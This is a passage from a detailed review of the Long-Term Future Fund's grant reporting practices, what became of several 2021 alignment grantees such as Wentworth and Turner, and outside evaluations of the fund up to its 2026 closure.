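The last column compares unreported grants with everything the managers recommended, because Bergal calculated the 11% that way. The fund didn't pay out every recommended grant. Of the $5,363,105 it paid between May 2023 and March 2024, unreported grants made up 9.9% and unnamed ones another 14.7%, almost a quarter in total. Donors could still see the amounts and purposes of the unnamed grants.

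Zhang wrote in the 2024 report that he didn't love making anonymous grants and had moved slightly against them over the previous year. Anonymity was meant for people with sensitive personal reasons or, less often, for research that might be dangerous to publicise. He suspected that some grantees now chose it because having a public funder can be annoying. He found this understandable in each case but thought it left everyone else less informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

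If Zhang was right, some of the people who asked for privacy would have applied even if reports had still been compulsory. That would weaken Bergal's argument for the policy but not refute it, because a few excellent applicants who would otherwise have stayed away could still make the policy worthwhile. In a 2023 essay on leaving the fund, Bergal still believed that the change had brought in better opportunities, but gave no examples or numbers.

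### From reasons to a database

Donors were also learning less about the grants that the fund did report. When the managers shortened their write-ups for December 2021, Bergal expected them to keep writing one-sentence summaries of most grants and longer accounts of the large or especially interesting ones. Instead, Bergal stopped requiring payout reports, and the fund began to rely on a public database of grants. The database showed who had received money and for what, but not why the managers had approved the grants or what had worried them.

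Bergal had hoped that individual managers would publish their reasoning on their own. Looking back in 2023, Bergal thought it obvious that busy people would not do this without active encouragement. Bergal gave only one example of a manager who had done so, Zhang's essay on lessons from grantmaking.

Bergal defended both changes by arguing that the fund could do good either by explaining its decisions, which would add to the community's shared knowledge, or by spending that time making more good grants. Bergal had always found the second more convincing for the LTFF, but admitted that others could reasonably disagree and that it was a pity so few reports had come out. This is a fair account of how to use scarce hours, but it leaves out what donors in the 2021 thread had cared about most, which was using the reports to check what the managers did with their money. Optional reporting also didn't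 save much time, since a manager could have written one line about a private grant as easily as about a public one.

The managers wrote at length about only some of the grants in the *April 2023* report, which came out that August. Explaining a new grant to Alexander Turner, Habryka regretted that he lacked the space and time to describe in depth how Turner's research had changed his mind. *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants* (Grilo, 2024) compared several funders and found that EA Funds gave one-sentence write-ups for the vast majority of its grants.

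Some of the few remaining long write-ups had one advantage over those of 2021, because managers wrote them with hindsight. Zhang published his original notes on a $200,000 grant to Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, and added in June 2023 that he had become less sure of the grant's value. In the 2024 report he described six grants out of 141, with results where he had them. He also recorded that two managers who had examined one of these projects closely didn't think it met the fund's standard. But he warned that his selection was probably unrepresentative, and he was often summarising grants that colleagues had investigated. In 2021 the manager who investigated a grant had usually written the explanation, even for weak grants.

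### Private grants in 2025 and 2026

The report covering the period that ended in March 2024 appears to have been the LTFF's last. Undisclosed grants continued elsewhere in EA Funds. In January 2025 Guy Raveh returned to the old thread after seeing that the Animal Welfare Fund had made a large grant without publishing the details.

Parikh wrote in EA Funds' closing announcement that the LTFF closed in August 2026 instead of passing to new managers because donors had trusted its existing managers to spend the money as intended.

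The new Transformative AI Fund promised to be "transparent by default". According to EA Funds' launch announcement, it will keep using the database and publish quarterly reports with totals by cause and grant size, and explanations of representative grants. It will leave a grant out of the database if its staff and the grantee agree that the work should stay private, but will still count the money in the totals. This is close to what DevonFritz proposed in 2021. The policy also gives the fund a say in whether a grant stays private, whereas the 2021 terms mostly left that to the applicant.

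EA Funds promised the first quarterly report by the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the new fund by its reports. Giving What We Can had evaluated the LTFF but decided it could not rely on that evaluation for a fund with a different team and scope.

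## Where the named researchers went

Two of the 17 named alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Alexander Turner, later described their careers or research in enough detail to compare with what the managers had expected. For Adam Shimi and David Reber, the latest evidence is the fund's notes on their second grants at the end of 2021.

| Recipient | Money in 2021 | What it produced | Latest position found |
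|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $35,000, then $50,000 from a private donor | Two theorems in the first six months, but none of the planned experiments | Still researching natural abstraction, end of 2025 |
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Not traced | Research scientist at Google DeepMind, since at least November 2023 |
| David Reber | $23,273 | Left the first project within months | Doctoral student at Columbia, late 2021 |
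| Adam Shimi | $77,355 | Independent research that Hubinger rated highly | Independent researcher, late 2021 |
| The other 13 | $917,956 | Not traced | Not traced |

Turner joined an AI company, and Wentworth's latest report on his research doesn't name an employer. The other 13 are marked "not traced", which means that nobody searched, so they may well have had long careers in alignment. Two later careers are too few to show how the group divided between companies, nonprofits, universities and other work.

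Turner is also a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones. None of the others has a confirmed link to it. Neither Turner nor Wentworth mentions a job at Anthropic or at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, but any of the other 15 could have worked at either or taken part in MATS.

### Wentworth's missing experiments

The fund paid Wentworth to build tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he worked mostly on that for about six months. He described the results in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (2021). He had planned to simulate physical systems in detail and check whether a short summary of one part captured everything that mattered to distant parts. He also wanted to see whether such summaries matched human concepts, and whether AI systems trained in a simulated world would learn them.

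All of these experiments needed an efficient way to calculate which information about one part of a system still matters far away. Calculating this directly is far too slow for realistic systems. Wentworth already had a method for linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, and hoped to extend it by treating small regions of more complicated systems as roughly linear. This failed because in chaotic systems, small uncertainties grow until they wipe out most long-range information, and he found that nobody can tell what will survive by looking only at a small region.

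Wentworth went back to theory and produced two main results. He was most excited about the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. According to the theorem, information travelling through a system is either perfectly preserved or completely lost in the long run, and only quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the system can preserve it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) illustrates this with a gas in a box. Collisions soon destroy any useful knowledge of how individual molecules are moving, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, and nothing else helps to predict the gas. Finding such quantities means solving equations, which is much easier than the original calculation.

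The second result generalised an older theorem in statistics about which probability distributions allow short summaries. The work took a couple of months, and Wentworth still wasn't sure how to apply the result.

After six months he had some of the theory but not the tools, and had not run the experiments. He felt he was very close to a first milestone, a program that would take in a simulation and report its natural abstractions. Hubinger was still impressed and recommended the $50,000 for open-ended research at the end of the year.

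Four years later Wentworth was still working on the same problem. His main advance was a theory of "natural latents", summaries that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system and that account for the connections between those parts. Wentworth thought they were arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem, but his main task in 2025 was to find the next one. His update doesn't mention the program that had seemed close in 2021. It lists basic questions as open, including how to represent natural abstractions and how to derive the laws that connect them.

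Hubinger had most hoped the research would help explain how AI models work internally. In 2025, Wentworth thought this side of the problem was much less well understood than the side concerned with physical systems.

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) wrote formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, including the Telephone Theorem, but also criticised his agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and methods. A commenter on the 2025 update thought Wentworth had tried to build a general theory from too few examples, and doubted that natural latents were much progress. The commenter also argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI system might not learn them naturally. That would undermine the hope of alignment by default, which was part of the project's original appeal. However, the commenter said they had not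 followed the work closely since summer 2024.

The grant helped pay for real mathematics and for part of a research programme that has lasted more than four years. It did not produce the test the fund had paid for. Wentworth, not Hubinger, made the most optimistic forecast about that test.

### Turner's change of subject

Habryka had doubted that Turner's work on impact measures would lead to much, but admired the way he worked. By November 2023 Turner was a research scientist on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team, according to his personal website, TurnTrout. His undated LessWrong profile lists the same job and includes a comment in which he defends Anthropic against government retaliation even though he worked for a competitor.

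His research had changed too. MATS's *Alex Turner*, a profile for prospective participants, credits him with a well-known approach to penalising side effects, but it mostly highlights other work. He proved theorems about when AI systems tend to seek power, and helped develop shard theory, an account of how human values form. He then worked with MATS participants on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it runs.

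That work began with a study of maze-solving AI agents. Later projects applied steering to the language models GPT-2-XL and Llama-2, and used steering vectors to discover behaviours that nobody had specified in advance. MATS calls the technique "now-staple", though the work it was describing came from its own programme.

Turner's later career fits Habryka's judgement of Turner himself better than it fits the project named in the 2021 grant. Researchers change subject for many reasons, so this doesn't show that Habryka was right about impact measures. By 2023, however, Habryka had changed his mind about at least some of Turner's research.

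### Two unfinished stories

Hubinger had hoped that the project funded by Reber's first grant would lead Reber to more safety research, perhaps theoretical work with Michael Cohen. But within months Reber and Cohen had stopped working together, and James Bernardi had taken Reber's place.

But Reber was still pursuing AI safety. By the end of the year he was doing a doctorate in AI at Columbia, and the fund gave him $20,000 to free up time over nine and a half months to read about safety and look for mentors. So Hubinger was wrong about the partnership but may have been right that Reber would continue in the field. His search for mentors suggests that the first project had not led to a lasting research relationship. It is unclear whether Bernardi ever got the demonstration to work.

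Shimi's outcome is also unclear. Gleave had expected him to look for a job during the funded year. In the December report by Bergal and colleagues, Shimi was still working independently and short of money. The fund added $17,355, and Hubinger said that he and his colleagues were still excited about the research. The report suggests that the original $60,000 was tighter than Shimi or the managers had expected, but it isn't evidence that Gleave's plan had failed, since the year's funding had probably not run out by then.

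### Bergal's favourites

None of the 17 was among the seven public grantees that Bergal named in August 2023 as examples of "great" grants. Three of the seven received grants listed in the 2021 reports: Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, David Krueger's lab at Cambridge and a forecasting tournament on existential risk.

Bergal also chose SERI MATS, as MATS was then called. The May report by EA Funds lists $60,000 for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, but only as general support, so it is unclear whether any of that money helped MATS. The remaining three choices were Manifold Markets, the YouTube presenter Robert Miles and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, none of whom the 2021 reports name.

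Filan's $5,280 grant paid for editing, transcription and recording space for a podcast of interviews with alignment researchers. In March 2021 each episode had between 200 and 400 downloads. Bergal thought informal conversations could reveal researchers' motives and confidence better than papers, but that it was too early to know how well the podcast would do.

Krueger's grant was larger, at $200,000. Gleave estimated that training in a lab focused on safety would save students six months to a year of catching up after graduation. He worried that experienced supervisors might soon become plentiful, which would make the lab less important. Even then, he thought the lab's short-term benefits alone just about justified the grant.

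The tournament's organisers planned to ask subject experts and forecasters with strong records 10 long-run questions about existential risk, and 20 short-run ones. Nobody can check a forecast about human extinction in time to reward it, so on the long-run questions the forecasters would earn more for getting close to another group's median answer. In the July report by Bergal and colleagues, Bergal hoped the tournament would produce estimates that outsiders would find more credible than those in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. The fund paid $200,000 of the $572,000 cost, and another donor paid the rest.

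Bergal didn't explain what made these grants great or how they compared with the others. Bergal had also written up two of the three 2021 grants, the podcast and the tournament, at the time. The list is a short passage in an essay mainly about the fund's problems, so an omission isn't a negative verdict. Still, the 2023 list leaves out Wentworth, whose second grant Bergal had named among the most exciting of the December cycle. Most of the seven entries are for training researchers, informing people or making forecasts, and only Kosoy's is clearly for individual alignment research.

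### Attempts to measure success

The closest thing to a systematic follow-up is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, June 2021), which looks at what became of the people and projects funded earlier, in November 2018 and April 2019. All of them had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere ran brief searches on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and mostly did not contact the grantees.

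| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, and found this disappointing at first but possibly about right for a fund that takes risks. The rate depends heavily on how one counts. Grants that met or exceeded expectations made up 48% of the total and 41% of the money, or 65% of the grants without the six that Sempere could find little about. Leaving those six out may be too generous, but counting them all as failures would be wrong, because Sempere followed up on some grants and found work that was unpublished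 or hard to find.

Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. This supports the 2021 managers' preference for track records. However, a quick web search probably favours people with an established online presence, and with only 23 grants the pattern could easily mislead. Commenters pointed out that the fund had changed a lot since 2018.

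Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private, although he shared them with some of the fund's managers. He thought a public negative review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong. Both published examples were positive. One was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow, which he rated as successful as expected, relying largely on its organiser's account.

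Giving What We Can evaluated the fund itself in 2023. Its report *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes a process that took about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning and correspondence. The researchers asked for information, worked out which questions would decide their recommendation, and discussed these with the organisation before investigating them. They acknowledged conflicts of interest, limited access to information and a lack of expertise in the subject.

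They gave the Long-Term Future Fund their top rating and allocated it half the budget of their own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. They thought it had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money, and they knew of no clearly better option for donors. But they wanted it to record more and better reasons for its grants and to answer applicants faster. They found no good reason to prefer it to a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which got the other half of the budget.

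These findings are about how the fund chose grants in 2023, so they are little evidence of whether the people it chose in 2021 succeeded. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed a new evaluation of the fund among its next priorities, but the fund closed before one took place. When Giving What We Can approached eight candidates in this area in 2026, only a fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready.

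Outsiders have continued to complain about the lack of information on results. *Review of past grants* examined a $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. A single grant chosen by a critic is not evidence of how grants usually turn out, but donors had no regular report in which to check whether it was typical.

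### What the money caused

Even a complete list of careers would not show how much the fund changed them. By 2021 Turner had worked on low-impact AI for three years, was a doctoral student and had already received two grants from the fund. He might have joined DeepMind without the third. Wentworth had already published the posts that impressed Hubinger when he received the $35,000, and a private donor paid for his next six months.

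Some grantees had other funding or prospects. Reber asked for only $3,273 because another funder had already given him some of what he needed. The grant to Amon Elders may only have brought his doctorate forward by a year.

Estimating the effect of the grants would require knowing what happened to similar people who did not get one. Applicants who narrowly missed the fund's standard would make the best comparison, and the managers' scores could help identify them. But the payout reports name only successful applicants, so outsiders can't make this comparison. Even the fund would have had trouble making it with so few alignment researchers in one year, especially as some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere.

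Robert Miles's videos went from about 20,000 views each to an average of 107,000 after the fund gave him $39,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. Sempere didn't credit the fund with all the views, because Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon. Sempere also didn't know whether the videos had produced any new researchers or donors, which mattered more than audience size.

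Grantees can sometimes say what they would have done without the money. Peter Hartree, who received $60,000 from a private donor to study independently and try out projects, described his experience candidly in a comment on the December report. The money lasted 11 months instead of six, but during a long difficult period his studies slowed to about a fifth of their earlier pace. He thought there was a strong case that several of his projects would not have happened without the grant. He also partly credited a friend who had persuaded him to apply. Such accounts are useful, although grateful grantees may overestimate a grant's effect. Sempere suggested making follow-ups easier by using the reviews that grantees already sent to the charity that administered the fund.

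Nobody outside the fund can find out what became of the unnamed grantees or their work. They include the alignment researcher who got $90,000 in the December cycle, a grant Bergal justified by the person's strong track record.
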